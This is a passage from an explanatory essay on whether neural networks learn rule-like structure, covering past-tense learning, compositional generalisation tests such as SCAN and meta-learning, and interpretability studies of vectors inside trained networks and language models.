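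Sound alone can't determine the past tense either. The past of "ring" is "rang" for a bell but "ringed" for a city surrounded by troops, and "wring", which sounds the same, becomes "wrung". Verbs made from nouns are usually regular, so a hockey player "high-sticked" an opponent, not "high-stuck" him. The -ed ending sounds like a t in "walked" and a d in "jogged", much as the plural -s sounds like an s in "cats" and a z in "dogs". Pinker and Prince thought one rule of pronunciation covered both endings, whereas a network built only for past tenses would have to learn the -ed pattern separately.

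Other evidence went against a sharp division between regular and irregular verbs. Adam Albright and Bruce Hayes (2003) had people rate past tenses of invented verbs. People rated regular forms higher when the verb sounded like existing verbs that are always regular, which should not matter if the rule ignores how a verb sounds. Albright and Hayes explained this with many rules of different strengths, so their result counts against a single rule that ignores sound, but not against rules in general. McClelland and Karalyn Patterson pointed out in 2002 that many irregular verbs are partly regular. "Kept", "felt" and "said" all end in t or d, as regular past tenses do, and a network can use this pattern while a list of exceptions does not.

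Both sides have drawn evidence from patients with brain damage. Some patients have more trouble with irregular verbs and others with regular ones, as one would expect if separate mechanisms handled the two. But in 1999 Marc Joanisse and Mark Seidenberg produced both patterns in a single network by damaging either its units for meaning or its units for sound. Irregular verbs depended more on meaning, and invented verbs more on sound. The two patterns therefore show that the system has distinct parts, but those parts need not be a rule for regular verbs and a list of irregular ones.

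### Better networks

Thirty years later, *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory* (Kirov and Cotterell, 2018) applied an encoder-decoder to the task, a pair of networks with attention of the kind built for machine translation. It read the verb and produced the past tense one sound at a time, and was given no information about which sounds are alike. Because it processed the sounds in order, it could distinguish *albal* from *albalbal*. It got about 99% of new regular verbs right.

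This answers the objections to the bad score and the bad encoding, which gave the 1988 paper much of its force. The objection to the sudden change in the training list also became weaker. By 1991, Kim Plunkett and Virginia Marchman had shown that a network can switch between correct and incorrect past tenses of individual verbs without such a change. They also found that children's errors look more like this than like a single dip that affects every verb at once.

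Whether such a network resembles people is less clear. Kirov and Cotterell reported that its preferences matched people's responses to Albright and Hayes's invented verbs better than Albright and Hayes's own model did. Maria Corkery, Yevgen Matusevych and Sharon Goldwater (2019) then trained the same kind of network several times from different random starting weights. The match with people varied a good deal from run to run, so a single good run is weak evidence about people. Even when they treated each run as one participant and pooled the answers, the network matched people less well than Albright and Hayes's older rule-based model did.

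German plurals are a harder test, because in English it is difficult to separate "regular" from "most common". German has several plural endings, and -s can attach to new words although it is rare. McCurdy, Goldwater and Lopez (2020) found that German speakers varied a great deal in how they formed plurals of invented nouns, and used two of the endings, including -s, more often for odd-sounding ones. The network did not reproduce this behaviour and preferred the most frequent ending. Pinker's side can fairly claim that a default ending is not the same as the most common one, but the speakers' answers also varied much more than a single default rule would predict.

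Xiaomeng Ma and Lingyu Gao (2022) trained transformers on English verbs. Performance on regular verbs depended on how many different regular verbs the network had seen, while performance on irregular verbs depended on how often each one appeared. Pinker and Prince had used two mechanisms to explain a similar contrast in people, but here it arose in a single network. On invented verbs, the network again matched people only weakly.

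Large language models read whole sentences, so they can tell whether "ring" means to sound a bell or to surround a city. This answers the objection about "ring", which still applies to any network that receives only the sounds of a verb. Invented words are a better test of what these models have learned, since they may have read every real past tense many times. In 2023 Leonie Weissweiler and colleagues gave ChatGPT a version of Berko's test in four languages. It did much worse than systems built for the task, especially in English, though this is weak evidence about the far stronger models of 2026.

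Valentin Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025) asked whether a language model's choices look more like rules or like comparisons with remembered words. They used invented adjectives, such as "cormasive", which could become "cormasivity" or "cormasiveness". They fitted a rule-based model and a similarity-based model to the training text of the language model GPT-J. The two models predicted GPT-J's choices equally well for adjectives with a predictable ending, but the similarity model did much better for adjectives that can take either ending. Even in the regular cases, the frequency of individual words also affected GPT-J's choices, whereas a pure rule would ignore frequency.

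Even a perfect match with human performance would not settle how children learn. Griffiths and colleagues cite estimates that a person needs 10 million to 100 million words to learn a language, whereas large models train on trillions.

### Same errors, different mechanisms

Errors like "goed" no longer count as proof that children have a rule, as they did before 1986, because a network whose builders gave it no rule makes the same kind of error. This result doesn't depend on the details of the 1986 network, so most of Pinker and Prince's criticisms of that network don't affect it. In a letter answering questions from Harnad, Pinker and Prince wrote that they had never claimed that such networks could not learn the past tense in principle. Their question was how people actually learn it.

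But "goed" isn't evidence against a rule either. Pinker and Prince sketched a symbolic program that collects possible rules from examples and gives each a strength, which rises by one whenever a new verb follows the rule. To choose a past tense, the program multiplies each rule's strength by how closely the verb fits the rule. Early on, "spoke" might score 0.75 (fit) × 1 (strength) = 0.75 and "speaked" 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, so the program produces "spoke". After two more regular verbs, "speaked" scores 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 and replaces it. This rule-based program moves from correct forms to errors much as the network does.

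Kirov and Cotterell avoided the question by counting any system that picks up predictable patterns as rule-governed. That definition covers their network, but it is so broad that it also covers a honeycomb and leaves Rumelhart and McClelland nothing to deny. On the stricter definition, a rule is an operation on a variable, so it treats every verb stem alike. The best behavioural test is to give the learner a verb unlike any it has met. In 1993 Sandeep Prasada and Pinker found that people add -ed to strange verbs such as "ploamph" about as readily as to ordinary-sounding ones, while the 1986 network did badly on them. A modern network that passed this test might have learned an operation on a variable, or it might have seen so many verbs that hardly any sound strange to it. Its answers would be the same in both cases, so researchers would have to look inside the network to tell which.

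Looking back after 25 years, Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) thought it was unclear who had won the debate. But they thought that the network's central ideas had spread widely, and that research on language had moved from abstract descriptions of what speakers know towards the statistics of what they hear. The theory of a rule plus a memory is no longer the only explanation of children's errors, but it still explains more simply than any network why people treat "forwent" and "prescinded" so differently.

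## Whether networks can recombine familiar parts

Someone who learns that "rick" is a verb can say "ricked" and understand "rick twice" or "rick before you eat". Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that symbol structures explain this ability to put familiar parts together in new ways, and that networks do not. Researchers have tested small networks for this ability since the 1990s, with mixed results. They usually train a network on some combinations of parts and test it on others.

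### A language of commands

Brenden Lake, a cognitive scientist, and Marco Baroni, a computational linguist, built a miniature language called SCAN for such tests and described it in *Generalization without Systematicity* (2017). A network has to translate SCAN commands into actions. The language has 13 words, six actions and 20,910 possible commands. "Jump left" means to turn left and jump, "jump around right" means to turn right and jump, four times, and "walk after run twice" means to run, run and walk. A symbolic program needs one rule for each modifier, such as "for *x twice*, do *x* and then *x* again". Once it knows the action for "jump", it can carry out every command that contains the word.

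Lake and Baroni trained 180 recurrent network designs, which read a command one word at a time. The table gives the best design's average score in each test.

| Commands kept out of training | Best score |
|---|---|
| A random fifth of all commands | 99.8% |
| Every command that needs more than 22 actions | 20.8% |
| Every combination with "turn left" | 90.3% |
| Every combination with "jump" | 1.2% |

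In the last two tests, the network did practise the bare command, "turn left" or "jump", and saw all the other verbs in every kind of combination. The two scores differ because commands such as "walk left" also include turning left, so the network had produced that action in many settings, but it had produced a jump only in answer to "jump". As with the canary and the robin in the first section, networks extend what they have learned to items with similar patterns, and this network had not learned a pattern for "jump" like those of the other verbs. On a scale where 1 means that two vectors point the same way and 0 that they are unrelated, its vector for "run" scored 0.73 with "look". The closest command to "jump" was "run", at 0.15.

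The network may have failed because nothing in its training showed that jumping is the same kind of thing as walking, so Lake and Baroni added a few combinations with "jump". Eight of them raised the score on the rest to 38.3%, and 32 raised it to 88.4%. The network could learn how "jump" combines, but only gradually, whereas a rule would have covered every case at once. The score for "turn left" was good, but one network that correctly carried out "jump right and turn left twice" failed on "jump right and turn left".

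Lake and Baroni suspected that people would find SCAN easy, but did not test them on it. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) replied that the tests do not necessarily measure strong generalisation. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) describes two later studies. In one, networks had to combine words they knew well, such as "jump", "around" and "right", in a new way. The results were more encouraging, but the researchers still concluded that the networks did not learn compositionally. In the other, convolutional networks did better than recurrent ones, though their errors were not systematic.

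### Practice at learning languages

As a remedy, the 2017 paper suggested training a network on many small languages with similar rules instead of on one. Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, reported that this worked. They called the method meta-learning for compositionality because the network learns how to learn a language.

Each training episode is a short lesson in a language that a program has just invented. Four of its words name colours and three do something to the colours around them. The network, a transformer with 1.4 million weights, receives 14 examples and has to answer new questions. In the next episode the same words mean something else, so it doesn't help to remember what "dax" meant. After 100,000 episodes, Lake and Baroni froze the weights and gave the network a language it had not seen. Part of such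 a lesson might look like this:

| Words | Coloured discs |
|---|---|
| dax | red |
| wif | green |
| zup | yellow |
| dax fep | red, red, red |
| wif blicket dax | green, red, green |
| dax kiki wif | green, red |
| dax kiki wif blicket dax | green, red, green, red |

A reader can infer from these examples that "fep" repeats the colour before it three times, "blicket" puts one colour on both sides of another, and "kiki" swaps what comes before and after it. The last example shows that "kiki" applies after "blicket". The word "zup" appears only by itself, as "jump" did in SCAN.

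The question might be "zup blicket dax kiki wif fep". The words before "kiki" mean yellow, red, yellow, and the words after it mean green, green, green. "Kiki" means that the second group comes first, so the answer is green, green, green, yellow, red, yellow. The network receives the question and all the examples in one string, with marks between them, and must produce the six discs in order.

Lake and Baroni gave the same kind of lesson to 25 people, who could look at the examples while they answered ten questions. The table compares their results with those from the best of the network's ten training runs, with its answers sampled in proportion to the probability it gave them.

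| | People | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Answers exactly right | 80.7% | 82.4% |
| Right when the answer was longer than any example | 72.5% | 77.8% |
| Share of errors that gave each word one colour | 24.4% | 56.3% |
| Share of errors with "kiki" that kept the order of the words | 23.3% | 13.8% |

The network got everything right when it always gave its most probable answer. Lake and Baroni report an average of 92.9% across the ten runs. Both kinds of error are natural guesses. A person who answers "dax fep" with red and blue has taken "fep" for another colour word, and one who answers "dax kiki wif" with red and green has assumed that the discs follow the order of the words.

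The similarity between the errors is weaker evidence than it looks, because Lake and Baroni trained the network to make them. They replaced the correct answers to some training questions with these mistakes, about as often as people had made them. A symbolic model that was given the true rules and sometimes made the same mistakes predicted people's answers about equally well. The network had a clearer advantage in another task, in which 29 people guessed what unknown phrases meant without seeing any examples. After training on some participants' guesses, it predicted the others' guesses better than the symbolic model did.

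The researchers also applied the method to SCAN, shuffling the meanings of words from one training episode to the next. The transformer's error rate on combinations with "jump" was 0.22%, compared with 99.27% with ordinary training. On commands that needed longer sequences of actions, the error rate was still 100%.

Lake and Baroni attribute the earlier failures to ordinary training, which had never rewarded networks for recombining parts. *Overcoming classic challenges for artificial neural networks by providing incentives and practice* (2024) extends this explanation to other old criticisms, such as that networks cannot learn from a few examples. The explanation is plausible, since a network trained on one fixed language can do well without treating "jump" as a verb. In their *Nature* paper, Lake and Baroni also said that they had successfully addressed Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge, but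 conceded that the method does not by itself handle kinds of generalisation the network has not practised. The important question is therefore how far the practice carries over to other tasks.

### Altered grammars

Goodale and Mascarenhas tested this on the version of the network that Lake and Baroni had trained only on correct answers and had described as perfectly systematic. They kept the original lesson and its examples, generated 100 new questions with Lake and Baroni's program, and tried each question with every assignment of words to colours. The network answered 51 questions correctly under all assignments, 24 under some, and 25 under none.

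One question the network failed closely resembles one it had passed. In the words of the lesson above, it passed "zup blicket zup kiki zup fep" but failed "dax blicket zup kiki zup fep". The answer to the first is six yellow discs, so a network that put the parts in the wrong order would still have got it right. The answer to the second is yellow, yellow, yellow, red, yellow, red. The network gave this answer for 46% of the assignments. For 24% it gave an answer that fits a different grouping of the words from the intended one, and for 30% it put all the yellow discs first and the two red ones last, which no grouping produces.

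When Goodale and Mascarenhas wrote to Lake, he suggested shuffling the order of the examples, in case the network had trouble with that particular order. Accuracy rose to 64%, but this does not support the claim that the network is systematic, since the order of the examples has nothing to do with what the words mean. Accuracy also varied with colour, which should not have mattered either. With the examples in their original order, accuracy on this question was 62% when the new word meant green and 16% when it meant yellow.

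They also changed the rules so that "fep" meant some number of repetitions other than three. The network had been trained on rules that produce between two and eight discs, and within that range it did worse as the number grew. It could not learn to repeat a colour nine times, or to output it just once. Outside the range, it failed even to copy an answer that was among its examples. When they trained new networks without any rules that produce four discs, those networks could not reliably learn "four times", although their training had included smaller and larger numbers.

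Lake and Baroni had conceded in advance the kind of failure seen at one and nine repetitions, and the network had never produced more than eight discs in training. Its consistent failure on 25 questions is more damaging, because those questions use the original rules and examples. Goodale and Mascarenhas conclude that Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge "still stands", because the network does not behave systematically and because the challenge was to explain systematic behaviour, not just produce it. Lake and Baroni do not appear to have published a reply.

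In their 2023 paper, the network learned 26 rules that had never occurred in its training, with over 99% accuracy, which seems to contradict the criticism. Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues offer an explanation in *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks* (2026). Rules as long as those 26 apply only to single colour words, because answers may not exceed eight discs. The network sees the whole pattern in an example and only has to put different colours into it. When they trained their own copy of the network, it was more than 93% accurate on all such single steps, however long the rule.

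The original tests required little more than that. Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, found that 179 of the 200 test languages used a set of rules that had already appeared in training under other names. In the 2026 study, accuracy fell from 98.4% to 64.5% as questions grew from two words to eight, all within the trained range.

Willkomm and colleagues' most telling experiment used two words, one that reverses the parts on either side of it and one that keeps them in order. The network reproduced every example. It was then asked questions with the reversing word, the order-keeping word and the reversing word again. In one version of the test, it got none of these right. Most of its wrong answers were the ones it would have given if all three words had been the reversing word. Yet when the researchers asked for the inner part alone, and separately for the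 last step applied to the correct inner result, the network got both right 98.8% of the time.

Lack of practice does not easily explain this failure, because the rules, lengths and parts were all familiar. But the failure depends on the network having to answer in a single attempt. Woydt and colleagues had criticised the method for giving the network no chance to check or correct its idea of the rules. The 98.8% result suggests that a network able to write down the inner result and continue from it, as current reasoning models do, would usually get the whole answer right.

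### What is new to a language model

Large language models get no special training in invented languages, but their ordinary training text contains an enormous variety of combinations. In 2023, Lake and Baroni gave their 14 examples and ten questions to GPT-4. It answered 58% correctly when the examples ran from short to long and 14% when they came in random order. Both scores were well below people's 80.7%, but they are weak evidence about the much stronger models of 2026.

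Griffiths and colleagues take a more favourable view of the evidence from language models. They cite a study of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, in which about 67% of the sentences it generated had a syntactic structure found nowhere in its training data. The model also produced new sequences of words at about the same rate as human writers. Some of this novelty could come from mistakes, since "the dog are barking" would probably count as new. But Griffiths and colleagues note that language models' new sentences are generally grammatical, although they may be false.

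The 67% figure rules out the idea that the model only repeats stored sentences, but it doesn't show that the model is systematic, meaning that it can handle *any* permitted combination of familiar parts. Every command in SCAN's random test was also new to the network, which got 99.8% of them right but failed on "jump". Phrases can be combined in so many ways that a long sentence easily has a structure of its own, and a model can produce such a sentence by joining pieces that it has often seen joined in similar ways.

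It is also hard to say which combinations are new to a model trained on trillions of words. "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" have both surely appeared many times in its training data. Researchers can't easily check whether a test sentence, or a similar one, was in that data, which may also include published tests such as SCAN along with their answers. Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026), in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, accept that this makes a strict test difficult and use a weaker one, in which a model sees ten worked examples of a task and then tries it on sentences with different combinations of words.

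The task was to identify which part of a sentence "not" applies to. The Qwen3-4B model was right 76% of the time when it had to write out that part, 70% when it had to put brackets round it, and 33% when it had to give only its last word. It never succeeded when it had to mark each word with a 0 or a 1. A system that could identify what "not" applies to should do about equally well in every format, though matching a row of digits to the words of a sentence adds a separate difficulty. GPT-J, an older model, did worse in the first three formats and also never succeeded in the fourth. Both models are small, so the results may not hold for the strongest models.

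Other researchers avoid the uncertainty by training their own networks from scratch. Qi, Ye and Bian (2026), in *What Do Current Systematic Generalization Tasks Miss?*, object that SCAN-style tests are too easy in another respect, because the command already lists the actions and their order. In their task, a network sees two boards of 36 digits and must find a series of moves that turns one into the other. The moves interfere with one another. For example, shifting a row left, a column up, the row back and the column back leaves only three digits in new places, so the moves are hard to infer from the result.

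The largest network solved 79.6% of ordinary test boards, but only 55.3% of a set built around interactions between moves and 15.8% of the hardest third. The gap remained even when solutions were no longer than those in training. It disappeared when the researchers limited the interactions, and also when they gave the network every move but the last. Knowing each part may therefore not be enough when the parts affect one another. The usual definition of systematicity leaves out these effects. But the task is also partly a search problem, and even a system with perfect rules for the moves could fail to find the right series of moves.

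All of this work involves a trade-off. Researchers know exactly what a small network has seen, but its failures may come from its size. A large model is more interesting to study, but nobody can be sure what is new to it. The open mathematical problems that language models solved in 2026 avoid this difficulty in one respect, since nobody had written the solutions. They show that models can combine known ideas in ways that nobody had managed before, but not that a model that can follow one arrangement of ideas can follow every similar one. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) cites a simple counterexample, in which models trained on statements of the form "A is B" often failed to learn that B is A.

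### The human standard

People also made mistakes in these experiments, getting nearly one answer in five wrong even with the examples in front of them. Griffiths and colleagues argue that networks trained to behave symbolically are therefore likely to describe human thinking more precisely than purely symbolic models, which are too regular. On this view, it is unfair to require a network to make no mistakes.

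Goodale and Mascarenhas reply that people can sometimes fail to use an ability they have. Someone who has had a bad experience with a man called Bill may stumble over a sentence about him, but nobody would conclude that they can't understand sentences with "Bill" in them. The symbolic model that sometimes lapsed supports this reply. It predicted people's answers about as well as the network did, so the errors in the experiment don't show which kind of system people are.

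A defender of networks can make the same distinction, as Griffiths and colleagues do for sentences that are too long or too deeply nested. People lose track of such sentences because their memory is limited, and some network failures may have a similar cause. But limited memory can't explain the failure to repeat a colour once, or the lower score when the new word meant yellow.

People can also be less rigid than the network. In another experiment, Lake and Baroni tested how often people and the network assume that a new word means something different from the words they already know. The network's answers followed this assumption 98% of the time, and people's answers 68% of the time. People tended to drop the assumption when they saw examples that contradicted it, but the network did so only after the researchers trained it on people's answers to the same questions.

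Nobody has yet given people the questions on which the network failed. Goodale and Mascarenhas are confident that people who had seen words for "three times" and "five times" would have no trouble with "four times", and they are almost certainly right. It is less clear how well people would handle several nested reversals. Willkomm and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not rule out the method as a good model of how people learn.

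## What researchers find inside trained networks

Researchers also look inside networks, because a network's answers often aren't enough to determine how it works. Anyone who has the weights can compute the activity of every unit, but interpreting the numbers is harder. Even a medium-sized language model produces thousands of them for each word at each layer. Few have a meaning of their own, just as no unit tracked "animal" after the table of canaries and salmon was rotated.

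### Reading, changing and rebuilding vectors

The simplest method is to train a small classifier, called a probe, to read information from the network's vectors. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer on 20 million games of Othello, in which two players place discs on a board of 64 squares. The training data contained only lists of moves, such as D3 and E3, with no description of the board. The network learned to predict the legal next moves almost perfectly, and a probe could read the positions of the discs from its vectors.

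A linear probe has one direction for each possible answer. It uses each direction as a set of weights on the network's activations and picks the answer with the largest weighted sum. Neel Nanda and colleagues found in 2023 that linear probes could read the Othello board if they were trained to identify which discs belonged to the player whose turn it was, rather than which were black. So a probe can fail because the researcher trained it to identify the wrong thing. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it.

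To find out whether it does, researchers change the vectors and see how the network's behaviour changes. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, altered the Othello network's vectors to represent a board on which a disc had changed sides or vanished. In 1,000 test games, the network's predictions matched the legal moves on the altered board almost exactly, even when several squares had changed.

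In a common variant called activation patching, the researcher copies a vector from one run of the network into another. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, gave the language model OLMo-2 a sentence in which an actor will see a student, followed by "the student will be seen by the", which should be completed with "actor". They copied in vectors from a run on the same sentence with "linguist" in place of "actor". In the early layers, the vector at the subject had the most effect on the answer, and in the late layers the vector at the last word did. Patching therefore shows where the information is at each layer. But a patch copies everything in the vector at once, so it reveals little about how the vector is organised.

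Rebuilding is more demanding. The researcher writes a formula for the vectors, replaces the originals in the network with the formula's results, and checks whether the network still works. If it does, the formula covers everything the network needs for that task. The formula may also contain distinctions that the network never makes. The researcher also has to guess the formula's form in advance.

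### More concepts than units

Much of this work assumes that each concept is a direction in the space of vectors, and that a vector is the sum of the directions for the concepts present. This assumption, called the linear representation hypothesis, has exceptions. For example, Joshua Engels and colleagues found that some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which needs two dimensions.

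If concepts are directions, a network can represent more of them than it has units, which is called superposition. Suppose two units have to represent chess, opera and volcanoes, three topics that seldom occur together. The network can place their directions 120 degrees apart, with chess at (1, 0), opera at (−0.5, 0.87) and volcanoes at (−0.5, −0.87). It reads a topic by taking a weighted sum in the same way.

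| Topics present | Activities of the two units | Chess reading | Opera reading | Volcano reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Chess and opera | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When a text is about one topic, a cut-off at zero gives the right answer. When it is about two, the readings are right but only half as strong. When it is about all three, the vector is the same as for a text about none of them. Superposition therefore works only when few concepts are present at once, the same condition that Hinton and colleagues set for coarse coding. Larger networks have much more room for concepts, because two random directions among 1,000 units typically overlap by only about 0.03. Nelson Elhage and colleagues showed in 2022 that small networks learn arrangements like this triangle by themselves when the concepts are rare enough.

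Superposition explains why single units are hard to interpret, and sparse autoencoders are an attempt to undo it. An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input. This kind takes a vector $h$ from the model, passes it through a hidden layer that usually has far more units than $h$ has numbers, and produces a rebuilt vector $\hat h$. A typical version trains to reduce

$$\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i ,$$

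where $f_i$ is the activity of hidden unit $i$, which is never negative, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the terms. The first term measures the error in the rebuilt vector. The second keeps most of the hidden units off. In the example, three hidden units would do, each with one topic's direction as its weights and a cut-off at zero. A text about chess turns on only the chess unit, which rebuilds (1, 0).

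In 2024 researchers at Anthropic used the method on one of their Claude models and found a direction, or "feature", for the Golden Gate Bridge. When they strengthened it, the model could hardly write about anything else.

Doubts about sparse autoencoders grew in 2025. That March, a Google DeepMind team that had published a large collection of them reported poor results on practical tasks, such as spotting harmful requests, and gave the research a lower priority. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders on the same data from different random starting weights. In one large case, two runs shared only about 30% of their features, though each run should find the same features if they are the model's own concepts. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also concludes that an autoencoder can work well without having reproducible features. Accurate rebuilding is weak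 evidence that the features are the model's own concepts, because a large enough set of arbitrary directions can rebuild a vector fairly well. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) therefore compares trained autoencoders with random baselines.

Zhang and McCoy tested sparse autoencoders on sentences where they knew which concepts to expect, such as "the actor will see the chef". Standard sparse autoencoders reproduced between 97% and 99% of the variation in six models' vectors. In 73% to 98% of comparisons, the best feature for a concept was more active when the concept was present than when it was absent, where chance would give 50%. The hypothesis that concepts are directions could still be true, since the method for finding them may be at fault.

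A list of directions also doesn't show how the directions are related. For the Othello board, linear probes use 192 separate directions, one for each of the three possible states of each of the 64 squares. Lee and colleagues replaced them with a probe that has one vector for each square and one for each state, and multiplies the two together as in Smolensky's tensor products. This probe was also 99% accurate, with 56,582 parameters instead of 98,304.

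Most of that reduction means little, because linear probes with two directions per square can separate three states and would need only 65,536 numbers. The arrangement of the square vectors is better evidence, because it reproduced the rows and columns of the board although the probe had no information about which squares were neighbours. Lee and colleagues suggest that the 192 directions are projections of this more structured scheme.

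### Putting a formula in place of the vectors

McCoy and colleagues tested the tensor product idea much more widely, by rebuilding the vectors rather than reading from them. Their simplest case works like this:

1. Train a network to reverse lists of up to six letters, so that Q M Z becomes Z M Q. One half of the network turns the list into a single vector of 64 numbers, and the other half writes the answer from that vector.
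2. Decide what the parts are. Here the fillers are the letters and the roles are their positions, counted from both ends, so Q is first from the left and third from the right.
3. Give each letter and each role a vector, and combine them into a tensor product. A further set of weights turns this into 64 numbers, which allows for any rotation or stretching of the network's space. Adjust all these numbers until the results are as close as possible to the network's own vectors.
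4. Feed the formula's vector to the second half of the network in place of the real one, and count how many lists it still reverses without a mistake.

They trained ten networks of this kind, and even the worst got 99.98% of the lists right. A formula that gave every letter the same role, and so recorded only which letters were present, did very badly, as did one that counted positions only from the left. A fourth formula identified each letter's role by its two neighbours, much as Rumelhart and McClelland's past-tense network split words into triples. It did worse than the successful formula despite having 729 roles instead of 21, so success does not come simply from having more numbers to adjust.

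The researchers repeated the test with four network designs on three tasks (copying, reversing and interleaving), then moved on to language models. Language models produce a vector for each word rather than one for the whole sentence, so the researchers first studied the full stop's vector, which might hold information about the whole sentence. They trained a separate network to reconstruct the sentence from this vector, then gave that network the formula's vector instead.

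| Test | Score with the real vectors | Score with the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Small networks, 12 combinations of design and task | Nearly 100% | 97.3% in the worst, over 99% in the rest |
| Seven language models, sentences like "The spy helped the poet" | 100% | 100% |
| Middle layer of GPT-OSS, sentences of varied structure | 71% | 96% |
| GPT-OSS doing six symbolic tasks | 76% on syllogisms, 94% or more on the others | Within 2.4 points on every task |

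The last row is the most important because the language model itself had to use the formula's vectors. GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, performed six tasks in arithmetic, logic, computer code and grammar, such as turning active sentences into passive ones. In all 25 layers, the researchers replaced its vectors for every part of the input that changed between questions with the formula's. The best formula used roles specific to each task, such as "second element of the list called y", and assumed that the vectors at each word contain that word and all the earlier ones.

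Because the formula is a sum, a researcher can change one part of it. If a small network is about to turn W X C into C X W, subtracting the formula's vector for "C in third place" and adding the one for "D in third place" makes the network write D X W instead. Similarly, the edit that moved "clever" from the doctor to the lawyer subtracted the vector for "clever" as the subject's adjective and added the one for "clever" as the object's. When GPT-OSS was changing sentences from the past tense to the present, edits that moved an adjective had the intended effect 98% of the time. The average across 31 kinds of edit in the six tasks was 90.3%.

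Such an edit has to change the vectors of later words too. When the researchers changed only the word's own vectors, replacing one word with another worked almost as well, but moving a word to a new role worked much less well. Information about how words are arranged is apparently more spread out than information about which words are present.

To test whether these edits change only a word's position in the sentence, the researchers compared two edits that both move "popular" from fifth word to eighth. One starts from "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian" and the other from "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian". If only position mattered, each edit should work on the other sentence. With phrases like "behind the tutor", the matching edit worked at least 94% of the time and the swapped one at most 7%. With clauses such as "who the professor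 stops", the swapped edit in some cases worked more than half the time, so position has some influence.

### Combinations the formula had not seen

A good fit does not prove that the network builds its vectors from reusable parts. The network might have an unrelated vector for each pair of letter and position, and the formula might have been fitted to them one by one. McCoy and colleagues checked this by withholding some pairs, such as C in third place, while fitting the formula. If the network stores unrelated vectors, the formula cannot predict the vectors for the withheld pairs.

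The researchers first tested the method on two networks whose internal workings they knew. One used a tensor product, and the other used a random vector for each pair. The formula fitted both networks well on familiar pairs, so the high scores in the table do not by themselves show that a network reuses its parts. On the withheld pairs, the formula succeeded for the first network and failed completely for the second.

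The networks' results were compared with a strict standard, the score a formula would get if it knew which letters were left over and guessed their order. With three letters in unfamiliar places, that guess is right one time in six. Almost all the networks and language models clearly beat this standard. In GPT-OSS, with two unfamiliar pairs, the formula scored 100% on code and grammar and 94% on syllogisms on the examples used to tune it, but only 43% on arithmetic, where guessing would give 50%.

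In this test, the combinations were new only to the formula, since the networks had seen them all in training. The result therefore doesn't contradict the failures of networks on new combinations of commands. McCoy and colleagues suggest that training may organise the vectors only for combinations that occur in it. Word2vec, for example, might place "king", "man" and "woman" in an orderly pattern, but it would have no sensible vector for "queen" if the word had never appeared in its training text.

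Zhang and McCoy used the same kind of formula to explain why the other methods work. From a fitted formula, they calculated what a linear probe should look like and what a patch should do, without training the probe or running the model on the second sentence. The calculated patches had almost exactly the same effects as real ones, with correlations above 0.999. They also repeated the king-and-queen arithmetic on lists of digits, allowing the question items as possible answers, and the small networks' vectors gave the right answer 99.2% of the time.

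### Variables in a language model

A formula for the vectors does not explain how the network produces and uses them. Yang, Campbell and colleagues studied this in Llama3-70B, an open model from Meta, in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025). They gave the model two examples of a pattern, such as "cat dog cat" and "pen sky pen", and had it complete a third, "fox cup". The pattern is ABA, so the answer is "fox". With "cat dog dog" and "pen sky sky", the pattern is ABB and the answer is "cup". The words were random, so the model could not rely on learned associations between them, but it was right 95% of the time.

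They found that the network completes the pattern in three stages, using different attention heads for each. (A head is one set of queries, keys and values.) In early layers, some heads compare the third word of each example with the first two and pass on the position of the match, which amounts to labelling the third word A or B. In middle layers, other heads use these labels to predict that the next item should be A. In later layers, a third group looks up which word is A in the current example and produces "fox". A program does much the same when it uses a variable's name to fetch its value.

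Patching supports this account. "Cat dog cat" and "dog cat cat" both end in "cat", but the last word is A in the first and B in the second. Copying the output of the early heads from one prompt to the other pushed the model towards the answer that fit the first prompt's pattern. Switching off the most important heads of any of the three kinds quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to nearly zero, while the researchers had to switch off almost all the less important heads to do the same. But they ran these tests on small sets of prompts in a single model. The labels also kept some trace of the actual words, so they are not fully abstract. Yang and colleagues suggest that this may be why the content of an argument affects how language models judge its logic.

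Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks from scratch on a similar task to see where such labels come from. They replaced each network's average vector for A with its average vector for B and measured the "flip rate", or how often the network switched to the other pattern's answer. A high rate means the network has an abstract label and uses it.

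The flip rate rose with the variety of the training data, from near 0% with 200 training examples to 100% with 100,000. Networks trained with a vocabulary of 100 words and two patterns solved new problems well, but their flip rate was only 5%, compared with 95% for ten patterns. So networks that score equally well can work quite differently inside. When each word always played the same role in training, networks with the small vocabulary learned which words were As and which were Bs, and failed when the researchers swapped the roles.

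The design of the network mattered much less. Even a network without attention reached a flip rate of 100% in all five runs, though it took about twice as long to train as a transformer. The resemblance between attention and looking up an address in memory therefore seems helpful but not essential. The small networks labelled the words in the way Yang and colleagues had found, but applied the pattern by a different method.

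Li and Webb found similar effects in a task that required binding. Given "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", the network should answer "tall". Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt had earlier found that language models solve such problems by attaching the same abstract label to a name and its attribute. Li and Webb's networks also learned to do this, and did so more reliably when the words in training varied more.

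### What the findings mean for symbols

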